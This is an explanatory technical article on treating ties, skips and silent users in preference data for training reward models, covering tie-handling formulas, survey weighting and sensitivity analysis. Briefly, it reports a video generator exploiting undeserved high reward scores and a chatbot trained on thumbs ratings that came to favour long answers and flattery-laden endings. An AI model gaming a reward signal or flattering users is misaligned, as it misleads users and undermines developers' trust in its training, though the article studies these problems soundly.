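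It's usually better to choose a thousand users at random and try hard to get a reply from each. If 40% of them reply, the worst-case range for the share who like an answer is 60 percentage points wide, compared with more than 99 for the feedback buttons at Google.

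## Handling ties and skips when the reward model is trained

When labelling ends, the developer has a file of choices, ties and, with good logging, skips. The reward model learns from this file by minimising a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's scores fit the labels less well. For one label on answers A and B, the standard loss is

loss = −z × log σ(d) − (1 − z) × log σ(−d)

Let d be A's score minus B's, σ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and z the rater's choice, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Each label changes d in proportion to z − σ(d), so labels for A raise d and labels for B lower it. A tie has no value of z, so the developer has to choose one or leave the tie out.

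### Four ways to count a tie

Suppose 100 raters compare A and B. Thirty choose A, 25 choose B, and 45 record a tie because they see no difference. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three standard rules for ties: "forget" them, "spread" each one as half a vote to each side, or "add" a full vote to both sides. A developer can also assign each tie to one side at random.

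| Rule for a tie | Votes for A and for B | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 30 and 25 | 0.18 |
| Half a vote to each side | 52.5 and 47.5 | 0.10 |
| A full vote to each side | 75 and 70 | 0.07 |
| Assign it at random | 52.5 and 47.5 on average | About 0.10 on average |

Under the first three rules, A stays five votes ahead because both sides gain the same number of votes. Dropping sincere ties therefore never changes which answer leads a single comparison, but it exaggerates the lead. In the idealised last training step, with a penalty strength of 0.5, a lead of 0.18 raises the odds that the language model writes A rather than B by 44%, compared with 22% for a lead of 0.10.

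Counting a tie as half a vote for each side sets z to ½. The push is then ½ − σ(d), which moves the two scores together until they are equal. A dropped tie adds no push, so the reward model can give two equally good answers very different scores.

Random assignment has the same effect on average but adds noise. In the example, it puts B ahead about 19% of the time. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that a scale with a tie option gives the same expected loss as A-or-B labels and has a statistical advantage when data are limited. Their proof assumes that the average label on either scale equals the share of the population that prefers A, an assumption that informative abstention would violate.

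They also suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This would give the grade a clear numerical meaning, but it asks raters to forecast other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. A rater who prefers B but expects most people to prefer A would have to choose A.

### When the rule changes the ranking

A reward model has to place many answers on one scale, and there the rule for ties can change the order. Suppose raters compare A with B, and a third answer to the same prompt, C, with B:

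| Comparison | Votes for the first answer | Votes for B | Ties | First answer's share without ties | First answer's share with half-votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% | 55% |
| C against B | 57 | 43 | 0 | 57% | 57% |

Nobody has compared A with C directly. The fitted model predicts that A would beat C 53% of the time if the developer drops the ties and 48% of the time if the developer counts them as half-votes, so the choice of rule reverses their ranking.

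Half-votes are the better choice here if the ties are sincere and the developer wants to rank answers by the net number of people they please. Replacing B with A would please 30 people and displease 20, a net gain of 10, while replacing B with C would please 57 and displease 43, a net gain of 14. Dropping the ties instead ranks the answers by how one-sided opinion is among people who have a preference.

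The reversal can happen only if tie rates differ between comparisons, and tie rates do vary with the question, the prompt and the rater's age. A developer can fit the reward model under both rules and examine the comparisons whose winner changes.

### What developers have done with near-ties

Meta's raters for Llama 3, a family of models from 2024, graded the better answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the training treated the first two grades alike and discarded the other two. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the Llama team as saying it would "discard samples with similar responses". They also describe how the developers of Qwen2, another 2024 model, had a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers, which kept near-equal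 pairs out of the data. In 2025, Nvidia's team also left comparisons with an average of zero out of reward-model training.

Discarding slight preferences is riskier than discarding ties. Suppose 60 raters call A slightly better and 40 call B significantly better. The Llama 3 rule, which discards slight preferences, keeps 40 labels for B and none for A. This reverses a 60% majority even though no rater abstained. A developer who wants strong preferences to count for more might accept that, but the rule gives mild preferences no weight.

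Other developers have kept the weaker labels but reduced their influence. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such methods. Llama 2's developers experimented with a required score gap that shrank from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". Nvidia's HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference. A third method replaces z with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. Developers choose all these numbers by hand.

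Half-votes are common when researchers evaluate models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena counted a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues did the same in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) with human judgements of social dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten raters judged each of 2,262 dilemmas and could choose either action, "neutral" or "not applicable".

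About 7% of the answers were neutral, and Taubenfeld and colleagues counted each one as half a vote for each action. They removed the few "not applicable" answers, which raters used to report an error in the dilemma. Leaving out the neutral answers did not change their main conclusions, but it could change whether a particular dilemma reaches the 80% agreement required for part of their analysis. If six raters choose one action, one chooses the other and three are neutral, agreement is 75% with half-votes and 86% without the neutral answers.

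Some evidence also supports dropping ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* tested four rating systems on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of the results were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved the accuracy of predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, even though those later votes included ties. With Bradley–Terry, for example, accuracy on votes about web-search models rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Deleting an equal number of results at random did not improve accuracy.

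The likely reason is that a strong and a weak model can both answer an easy question well, and counting the tie as half a win for each brings their overall ratings too close together. This is a weaker argument for dropping ties from reward-model training, because a reward model scores single answers, and two equally good answers to an easy question should get similar scores even if one came from a much better model.

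### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Instead of converting ties to votes, a developer can use a formula that gives them their own probability. The two best-known versions date from 1967 and 1970. Write a for e^s(A) and b for e^s(B), where s is an answer's score. Rao and Kupper's model is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + θb)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)]

The tie parameter θ is at least 1, and at 1 the model has no ties and reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equal answers tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so at θ = 3 they tie half the time. Rao and Kupper reasoned that people can't detect very small differences. In their model, a rater perceives the gap between the scores with some random error and declares a tie unless the perceived gap exceeds log θ.

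Davidson's model is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

Here ν controls how often ties occur. When ν is 0 there are no ties, and when ν is 1, answers with equal scores tie half the time. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins for A to wins for B to depend only on the two scores, however often raters declare ties. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't have this property.

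The two models give different results for the first example, which had 30 votes for A, 25 for B and 45 ties. When fitted to that comparison alone, Davidson's model puts A ahead by 0.18, the same lead as if the developer had dropped the ties. Rao and Kupper's model puts A ahead by 0.13, because in that model the many ties count as evidence that the answers are close.

Both models normally use a single tie parameter for all comparisons, which can affect the ranking when there are several. When we fit the models to the 200 votes on A, B and C, both rank C above A, by 0.20 under Rao–Kupper and 0.11 under Davidson. A shared parameter can't fit both the 50 ties in one comparison and the absence of ties in the other. If each comparison had its own parameter, Davidson's model would rank A first again. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different settings call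 for different values of the parameter, so a developer might at least fit separate values for factual questions and creative writing.

A model designed for ties doesn't always fit better. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* reports, as an unexpected result, that Davidson's model fitted the data clearly worse than all three simple rules. But the data were results for competing algorithms, and many of the ties came from a rule that treats slightly different results as equal, so this is weak evidence about human raters.

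*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the Rao–Kupper model to train a reward model for generated video. It sets θ = 5, so the probability of a tie between two videos with equal rewards is two-thirds. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the Rao–Kupper model to turn the results of a tournament between moral arguments, including ties, into rewards for training.

The Rao–Kupper model also extends to graded labels. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that it is an *ordered logit*, a model that divides a scale into bands with cut-off points. Afsharrad and colleagues add cut-off points so that "slightly better" and "significantly better" each have their own band, and they learn the positions of the cut-offs during training.

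### Experiments with ties in training

Most of the experiments use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's score is then β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model), where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss is otherwise the same as the one above, so DPO has the same problem with ties.

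Chen, Yang and colleagues built Rao–Kupper and Davidson variants of DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. In the translation tests, a model translated each sentence 32 ways and an automatic metric scored the results. The researchers treated the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two closest in score as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made its results worse. When trained with the ties, the two variants performed about as well as ordinary DPO did without them, while changing the starting model less.

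The larger effect was on the scores of tied pairs. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, the score gaps of new tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13 at β = 0.1, so the model strongly favoured one of two near-equal translations. With the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation was 1.3. That version also classified new pairs as clear or tied more accurately, at 73% compared with 60%. Accuracy rose from 33% to 72% on tied pairs but fell from 87% to 75% on clear pairs.

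Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, tested a similar method, also named TODO, on ties that people had recorded. They trained the open model Mistral-7B on Chatbot Arena votes, and on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers and equal scores counted as ties. The table gives the share of new, untied pairs on which the trained model favoured the right answer:

| Training data | Ordinary DPO | TODO |
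|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When both were trained on data with ties, TODO beat ordinary DPO by about two points on the human votes. Its advantage was one point over ordinary DPO trained without the ties, which is the fairer comparison for a developer who would otherwise drop them. The UltraFeedback test had 1,500 pairs, so an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of about one point. TODO did slightly worse on UltraFeedback when its training data included ties.

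Some of TODO's benefit is unrelated to ties. Its largest gain with Mistral-7B on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 66.2% to 71.0%, came from training data with no ties. The improvement is probably because the method also requires a larger score gap before it counts a clear preference as learned.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They compared their best method with the three hand-set methods on both datasets, using three language models and two benchmarks. Their method had a higher average score than all three in seven of the 12 comparisons. With Llama and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on one benchmark, compared with 80.2% for the best hand-set method, but with Mistral it scored 77.9%, compared with 80.0%. These results support learning the cut-offs from data, though they don't isolate the effect of keeping ties.

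*RENEW* (2026) isolates the effect of dropping ties rather than setting z to ½, but in a different field. It trains models to predict what happens in simple games, using preferences from a simulated judge. The differences were small and inconsistent, and most were within the margin of error.

*SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for video, gives a reason to keep ties even if average accuracy hardly changes. Training only on winners and losers doesn't limit how much scores vary among good videos, and a generator can learn to exploit the ones with undeserved high scores. *SoliReward* also warns that wrongly pairing videos as ties makes the reward model less able to tell good from bad. Overall, the experiments provide reasonable support for keeping sincere ties, but only weak support for any particular formula.

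### Do raters who must choose in a tie pick at random?

Many datasets offer no tie option, so the ties are hidden among the ordinary labels. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the effect on the scores. They assume that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and that those who would have recorded a tie choose each answer half the time. If D is the true score gap, an ordinary reward model then learns

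learned gap = D + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−D)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−D))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to D, so it shrinks the gap between the two answers, but it never reverses their order. With θ = 5, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose undoing the shrinkage during training. With θ = 5, this raised a very small model's accuracy on new pairs from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained with the correction won 56% of its non-tied comparisons with a model trained by ordinary DPO when one language model judged them, and 54% when another did.

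They never test the assumption that raters choose at random, and they had no human labels with ties. In a further experiment, two language models marked which pairs were ties in an existing dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. One marked 847 and the other 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on which model was judging.

If raters share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, the correction can enlarge the resulting error, which it was not designed to remove. Suppose 27 of the 45 indifferent raters in the first example pick B, so that B wins by 52 to 48. The learned gap is then 0.08 in B's favour, and the correction with θ = 5 would increase it to about 0.14.

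Asking some of the raters who recorded a tie to choose anyway would test the assumption that forced labels are random. If they pick the longer answer much more than half the time, the assumption is false for similar comparisons.

When the developer assigns the winner of a tie, the choice really can be random, and such ties can also help correct a reward model that favours an irrelevant feature. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred answer and change only a feature that shouldn't matter. They treat the two versions as a tie and choose the winner by chance. If the reward model has learned to favour that feature, training on the tie pushes the two scores back together, with a force proportional to σ(d) − ½.

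A tie does not change the reward model if the model already scores the two responses equally. Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest score gaps, which reduces the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection does, but with fewer ties. Sincere ties from raters could also reduce this reliance, for example when people judge a short and a long answer equally good. But a large gap on a human tie might also mean that the rater was careless, so developers should check such ties before giving them extra weight.

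### Why a skip is not a tie

A sincere tie is evidence that a rater finds two answers equally good, but a skip isn't, so coding a skip as half a vote for each side can hide a large difference. Suppose 100 raters compare program A, which works, with program B, which doesn't, and only ten can check the code. Nine of them choose A, one chooses B, and the other 90 raters skip. Based on the ten votes, A leads by 2.20 in log-odds. If the developer codes the skips as ties, the vote becomes 54 to 46 and the reward model learns a lead of only 0.16.

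Half-votes don't correct a reversed majority either. With 300 labels for A, 320 for B and 380 skips, they give A 49%, the midpoint of the worst-case bounds. Dominitz and Manski would attach a 19-point margin of error to that figure, but the loss can't represent that margin and would treat the 380 skips as 380 observations that the answers are equal.

Leaving skips out of the loss amounts to assuming that the preferences of raters who skipped are split like those of raters who answered. It is still the better default if the developer keeps the number of skips with each comparison.

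Some scales merge ties and skips. Afsharrad and colleagues use the middle of their scale both for raters who find the answers about equal and for raters who are unsure which is better. A form that offers this middle option but no separate skip records the 90 people who can't read code as seeing no difference.

### How raters who skip less gain weight

The total loss is a sum over labels, so a rater who labels more comparisons has more influence on the scores. In a pooled fit, the most responsive of the workers who sorted financial complaints would count 1.29 times as much as the least responsive.

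The imbalance can be much larger between groups. Suppose the 100 raters from the parking-fine example see 1,000 similar comparisons, each between a plain answer and a legalistic one. The 60 second-language readers respond to 30% of them and give 18,000 labels. The 40 native readers respond to 90% and give 36,000. Two-thirds of the labels come from 40% of the raters, and the legalistic answers win by 30,000 to 24,000. The reward model can apply this preference to new questions, including short ones that nobody would have skipped.

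Averaging the labels within each comparison, as Wang and colleagues do, stops comparisons with many labels from dominating those with few. But it doesn't restore the balance between raters, because native readers still supply 36 of the 54 labels on a typical comparison.

Dropping ties also gives less weight to raters who record more of them. If those ties are sincere, counting each as half a vote for each response avoids this, because every rater then contributes one full vote per comparison.

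## Correcting the recorded majority

If one group of raters responds less often than another, a developer can give each of its labels more weight. *Inverse-probability weighting* does this by dividing each label by its group's response rate. If one in five raters in a group responds, each label from that group counts as five.

Suppose 1,000 raters belong to two groups of 500. In group X, 400 prefer A and 100 prefer B, while in group Y, 200 prefer A and 300 prefer B, so A has a 60% majority overall. In the first case below, 20% of X and 80% of Y respond, regardless of which option they prefer. In the second, 50% of A's supporters and 80% of B's respond in both groups.

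| Response depends on | Group | Labels for A and B | Weight of each label | Weighted votes for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | X | 80 and 20 | 5 | 400 and 100 |
| Group | Y | 160 and 240 | 1.25 | 200 and 300 |
| Preference | X | 200 and 80 | 1.79 | 357 and 143 |
| Preference | Y | 100 and 240 | 1.47 | 147 and 353 |

In the first case, B leads the raw count by 260 to 240, and weighting restores the true result of 600 to 400 for A. In the second, B leads the raw count by 320 to 300, and weighting gives A only 50.4%. Weighting relies on the silent members of each group having the same preferences as the members who answered, which is false in the second case, so it can correct only the bias that the observed traits explain.

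Weighting the groups can even turn a correct winner into a wrong one. Suppose 60% of A's supporters and 90% of B's respond in group X, while 20% of A's and 50% of B's respond in group Y. A, the correct winner, wins the raw count by 280 to 240 because group X, which favours A, also responds more. Weighting removes that advantage but leaves the bias against A within each group, so B wins by 531 to 469.

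*Post-stratification* weights each group to match its known share of the population, which gives the same result as inverse-probability weighting when group membership is the only trait used. Petrova and colleagues used it in HUMAINE, their comparison of 28 language models. They estimated how a rater's age, ethnicity and politics shift each model's score, then weighted the groups to match the census. If a rater's group for one of these traits was unknown, they set the adjustment for that trait to zero.

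*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) ranks models from incomplete labels under two assumptions. The first is *positivity*, which means that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. If nobody in group X responds, there are no labels from that group to reweight. The second is that labels are *missing at random* given the context, which in the paper's main example is the prompt. A developer who adjusts only for the prompt would miss any difference between the raters who answer it and those who skip it.

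Pollsters rely on the same assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 2018 warning that weighting works only if "respondents mirror non-respondents within weighting categories".

### What large weights do to accuracy

A label with a weight of five carries its own chance error five times over. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistics language R, gives the usual formula for the loss, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965:

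design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / average weight)²

The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. In the first two-group case, the design effect is 1.56, so the 500 labels are equivalent to about 320 equally weighted ones.

If only 2% of group X respond, the developer has eight labels for A and two for B from that group, each with a weight of 50. The full set of 410 labels then has an effective sample size of 39. Weighting still gives A a majority of 600 to 400, but if two of those eight raters had chosen B, the result would have been a tie. The developer could cap the weights at 10 to limit each rater's influence, but B would then win by 320 to 280. Recruiting more people from group X is a better remedy than full or capped weighting.

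Kish's formula can understate the effective sample size. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* explains that Kish derived it for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. In the first two-group case, the groups have very different preferences, so fixing their sizes also removes some chance variation. In a large population with the same proportions, the 500 labels would be about as accurate as a random sample of 436.

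### How different the silent raters would have to be

A *sensitivity analysis* starts from the weighted result and measures how wrong its assumption would have to be to change the winner. In the first two-group case, the weighted result implies that 72% of the 500 silent raters prefer A. B would have the majority only if that share were below 52%, so A would keep its majority even if the assumption were quite wrong. In the second case, the weighted result implies that about 204 of the 380 silent raters prefer A. A needs 200 of them to draw level, so an error of only a few raters could change the winner.

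Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, offer a more general version. They compare the weights an analyst used with the ideal weights, which would also account for a trait the analyst left out. The bias from the omission is

bias = ρ × √(V × W × s / (1 − s))

The analyst can calculate V, the variance of the recorded preferences, and W, the variance of the weights after scaling them to average 1. The other two terms are unknown: s is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the error, and ρ is the correlation between the error and the preference. An omitted trait therefore does harm only if it affects both who responds and what they prefer.

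Their *robustness value* is the level of s at which the winner changes when s and ρ² are equal. Hartman and Huang calculated it for two polls before the 2020 US presidential election, weighting for age, sex, ethnicity, education, party and religion. In Michigan, Joe Biden led by 4.6 points after weighting, and the robustness value was 0.11. In North Carolina, Biden led by 0.7 points before weighting and Donald Trump led by 0.4 after it, with a robustness value of only 0.01. Trump won the state, so weighting corrected the winner, but accounting for almost any omitted trait could have put Biden ahead again.

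The number is easy to misread when the weights are nearly equal. It is about 0.23 in the first two-group case and 0.08 in the second, and both seem to compare well with Michigan's. But the weights in the second case differ so little that 8% of their variation is small, and a typical error of 3% in the weights would be enough to reverse the winner.

Hartman and Huang also show how to handle a trait that the survey recorded but population statistics don't cover. After weighting, 67% of respondents in Michigan said they were following the election very closely. The researchers tried every possible figure for the population, from 0% to 100%, and the estimate barely changed. A developer who knows the first language of the raters who answered, but not of those who didn't, could run the same test.

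### ImplicitRM: a reward model for silent users

Users who never click a feedback button may still copy or share an answer they like. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to train a reward model on such actions. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two things:

copy = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer, and action is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on it. A copy happens only when both are 1, so every answer belongs to one of four groups:

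| Group | Likes the answer | Disposed to act | Copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

An uncopied answer could belong to any of the last three. ImplicitRM has one estimator for the probability that a user likes an answer, p, and another for the probability of action, t. Both are small neural networks on top of the same frozen language model. For an uncopied answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

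p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the result is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Training then counts the answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked, updates both estimators, and repeats the calculation. When training ends, the developer keeps the preference estimator as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that this training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from the users' true preferences, if the estimated probabilities of the four groups equal the true ones. This assumes a lot, because a developer who knew those probabilities would already have solved most of the problem. The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, a user's disposition to act is unrelated to whether they like the answer, which excludes informative abstention.

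The team tested ImplicitRM on three labelled datasets after hiding most of the information in the labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true preferences and 0 for predictions no better than the average:

| Dataset | Uncopied answers counted as disliked | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
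| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods don't treat it that way either. One of them, SelectMix, had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on the first two datasets.

The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, with another language model as the judge. On the safety benchmark WildGuardMix, a chatbot based on Qwen2.5 scored 0.88 with ImplicitRM, 0.84 with SelectMix and 0.77 when training counted uncopied answers as disliked.

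### One number, two explanations

The feedback log shows how often users copy an answer, which is p × t, where p is the share of users who like the answer and t is the share of those users who copy it. A 30% copy rate could mean that 60% like the answer and half of those copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. More data would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

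Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, describe the same difficulty for any dataset that labels only some of its positive cases. A model can fit the records perfectly by assuming that every positive case is labelled and that every unlabelled case is therefore negative. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes this problem in medical records, where an unlabelled patient may have a low chance of the outcome or a low chance of getting the label.

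The log alone isn't enough to separate the two probabilities. Bekker and Davis suggest assuming that the chance of a label depends on only some of the known features, and that certain cases are definitely positive. For example, suppose the chance that a satisfied user copies an answer depends only on the topic, and some factual answers are so plainly right that everyone likes them. If users copy half of those, then they copy half of all the factual answers they like. If they copy 30% of factual answers overall, they must like 60% of them.

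Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that the two probabilities can also be separated if both follow logistic curves with different parameters. The answer then depends on the shape assumed for two curves that nobody can observe separately.

The published description of ImplicitRM includes no comparable restriction. Its two estimators have the same design and input. Swapping them would not change the predicted copying rate, so the log can't show which one has learned preference.

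The good results may be partly due to how the researchers simulated feedback. They set the chance of action at 1 for liked answers and one half for disliked ones, then hid or revealed positive feedback at random until a chosen share of liked answers had it. As described, this makes every liked answer equally likely to be copied, which leaves out the problem that motivated the method, that users copy good factual answers but seldom copy good conversation. Switching off the learning of action probabilities still lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65, so it isn't clear what the estimator of those probabilities had learned.

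### Adding outside knowledge about who clicks

Thumbs-down ratings help but don't solve the problem. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that a developer then knows two numbers, the total ratings and the positive ratings, but has three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users.

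Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. These figures fit a case where 30% of answers are good, satisfied users respond about 17% of the time, and dissatisfied users respond about 14% of the time. They fit equally well if 70% of answers are good and the response rates are about 7% and 33%.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on simulated ratings of about 10,000 answers in 18 topic groups. According to GPT-4's scores, 62.5% of the answers were good. Dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, depending on the topic.

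| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 26% |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 38% |
| Different rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the same in every topic | 85% |
| Different rates in every topic, with little outside knowledge | 30% |
| Different rates in every topic, with outside knowledge | 55% |

The best method used outside knowledge that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with wide margins around both figures. But 7% was also the average rate for satisfied users in the simulation, so the method started with a nearly correct value for one of the two figures. Its 95% interval for the share of good answers still ran from 38% to 72%, too wide to show whether most answers were good.

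The researchers also warn against choosing a correction by how well it predicts the ratings. Their simplest statistical model predicted the ratings almost as well as the best one, but its estimate of the share of good answers was off by 26 points.

### Tests on real people who stayed silent

Neither team tested its correction on real users who had given no feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, shows the problems such a test would face. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click when a conversation was ending in thanks and flattery. The developers stopped using these models as a direct training target and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

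Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan used real abstentions from workers who sorted financial complaints. But whenever a worker responded, they replaced the worker's answer with the correct category, so the study tests how to choose questions rather than how to recover a hidden preference.

The best tests on real non-responders come from surveys, such as the turnout study by Li and colleagues, who could check their results against official figures. They also considered a correction that relies on randomly varied invitations. The survey had varied an advance postcard, the questionnaire, the study's title and the visibility of a cash incentive, but these had so little effect on who responded that the correction was useless. A developer planning to randomly assign payments or reminders should first check that they change the response rate.

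*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applies another correction to the American National Election Studies, where about 65% of the people invited in 2024 did not take part. It uses respondents' ratings of the interview to gauge how willing they were to respond. The correction substantially changed the results for a few questions about attitudes and barely changed them for most. There is no official record of attitudes to check the correction against, but the result suggests that abstention will matter for some kinds of comparison and not for others.

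### A reporting standard

Every correction depends on an assumption about the raters who did not respond, so a developer should publish the uncorrected figures beside the corrected one. For each important comparison, it is enough to report the response rate, the recorded share, the worst-case bounds from the earlier calculations, the weighted estimate, and a verdict. The verdict is "undetermined" whenever the bounds include one half.

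| Comparison | Response rate | Recorded share for A | Bounds | Weighted estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, response depends on group | 50% | 48.0% | 24% to 74% | 60.0% | Undetermined |
| Two groups, response depends on preference | 62% | 48.4% | 30% to 68% | 50.4% | Undetermined |
| Panel of 20: 12 for A, 5 for B, 3 silent | 85% | 70.6% | 60% to 75% | Not calculated | A |

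The first two rows get the same verdict, although one weighted estimate is exactly right and the other is 10 points off. This is deliberate, because the labels don't show which estimate is right.

A report should state the denominator of its response rate. The panel's 85% response rate is out of 20 invited people, and the verdict holds only for those 20. A claim about all users would also have to account for sampling error in selecting the panel. For the weighted estimate, the report should list the traits used for weighting and give the effective sample size.

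When the verdict is "undetermined", the developer can add the result of the sensitivity analysis, such as "A has the majority unless fewer than 52% of the silent raters prefer it". Readers can judge that claim for themselves, which they can't do if the developer reports only a winner.

### What to do with an undetermined comparison

If the decision is important enough to justify the expense, the best option is to follow up with a sample of the raters who abstained. Until the results arrive, a developer deciding whether to release a model shouldn't count the comparison as a win for either side.

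For training, the simplest choice is to leave the comparison out and let the reward model score the two answers from what it learns from other comparisons. But comparisons with low response rates may share a subject or a style. If many raters skip long legal texts, dropping every undetermined comparison would remove most of the evidence about legal questions.

Another option is to account for the uncertainty during training. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) presents a version of DPO designed to withstand uncertain preference labels, and reports that it handled noisy labels better than ordinary DPO. A simple way to apply the idea to missing labels is to minimise the largest loss that any population share within the bounds could produce. When the bounds run from 30% to 68%, the score gap that does this is zero. When they run from 55% to 68%, it is 0.20,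 the gap that fits a 55% majority. The reward model then learns a preference only as strong as the bounds support, though a gap of zero still treats the answers as equally good when this has not been established.

AI judges can supply the missing labels cheaply, but they are biased too. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a small set of human labels to correct a larger set of AI labels. The AI judge also labels the comparisons that people have judged, and the average difference between the loss on its labels and the loss on the human labels estimates its bias. The method subtracts that difference from the loss on the larger set, after adjusting for any difference in how the two sets of answers were produced. But if the human labels come only from willing raters, the correction pulls the AI labels towards the recorded majority.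 The human labels therefore have to come from a random sample with nearly full response.

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to pick a single winner. For the parking-fine question, the chatbot could give the plain answer and offer the legal detail to anyone who wants it. That would serve both groups of raters, including the ones who never gave a label.
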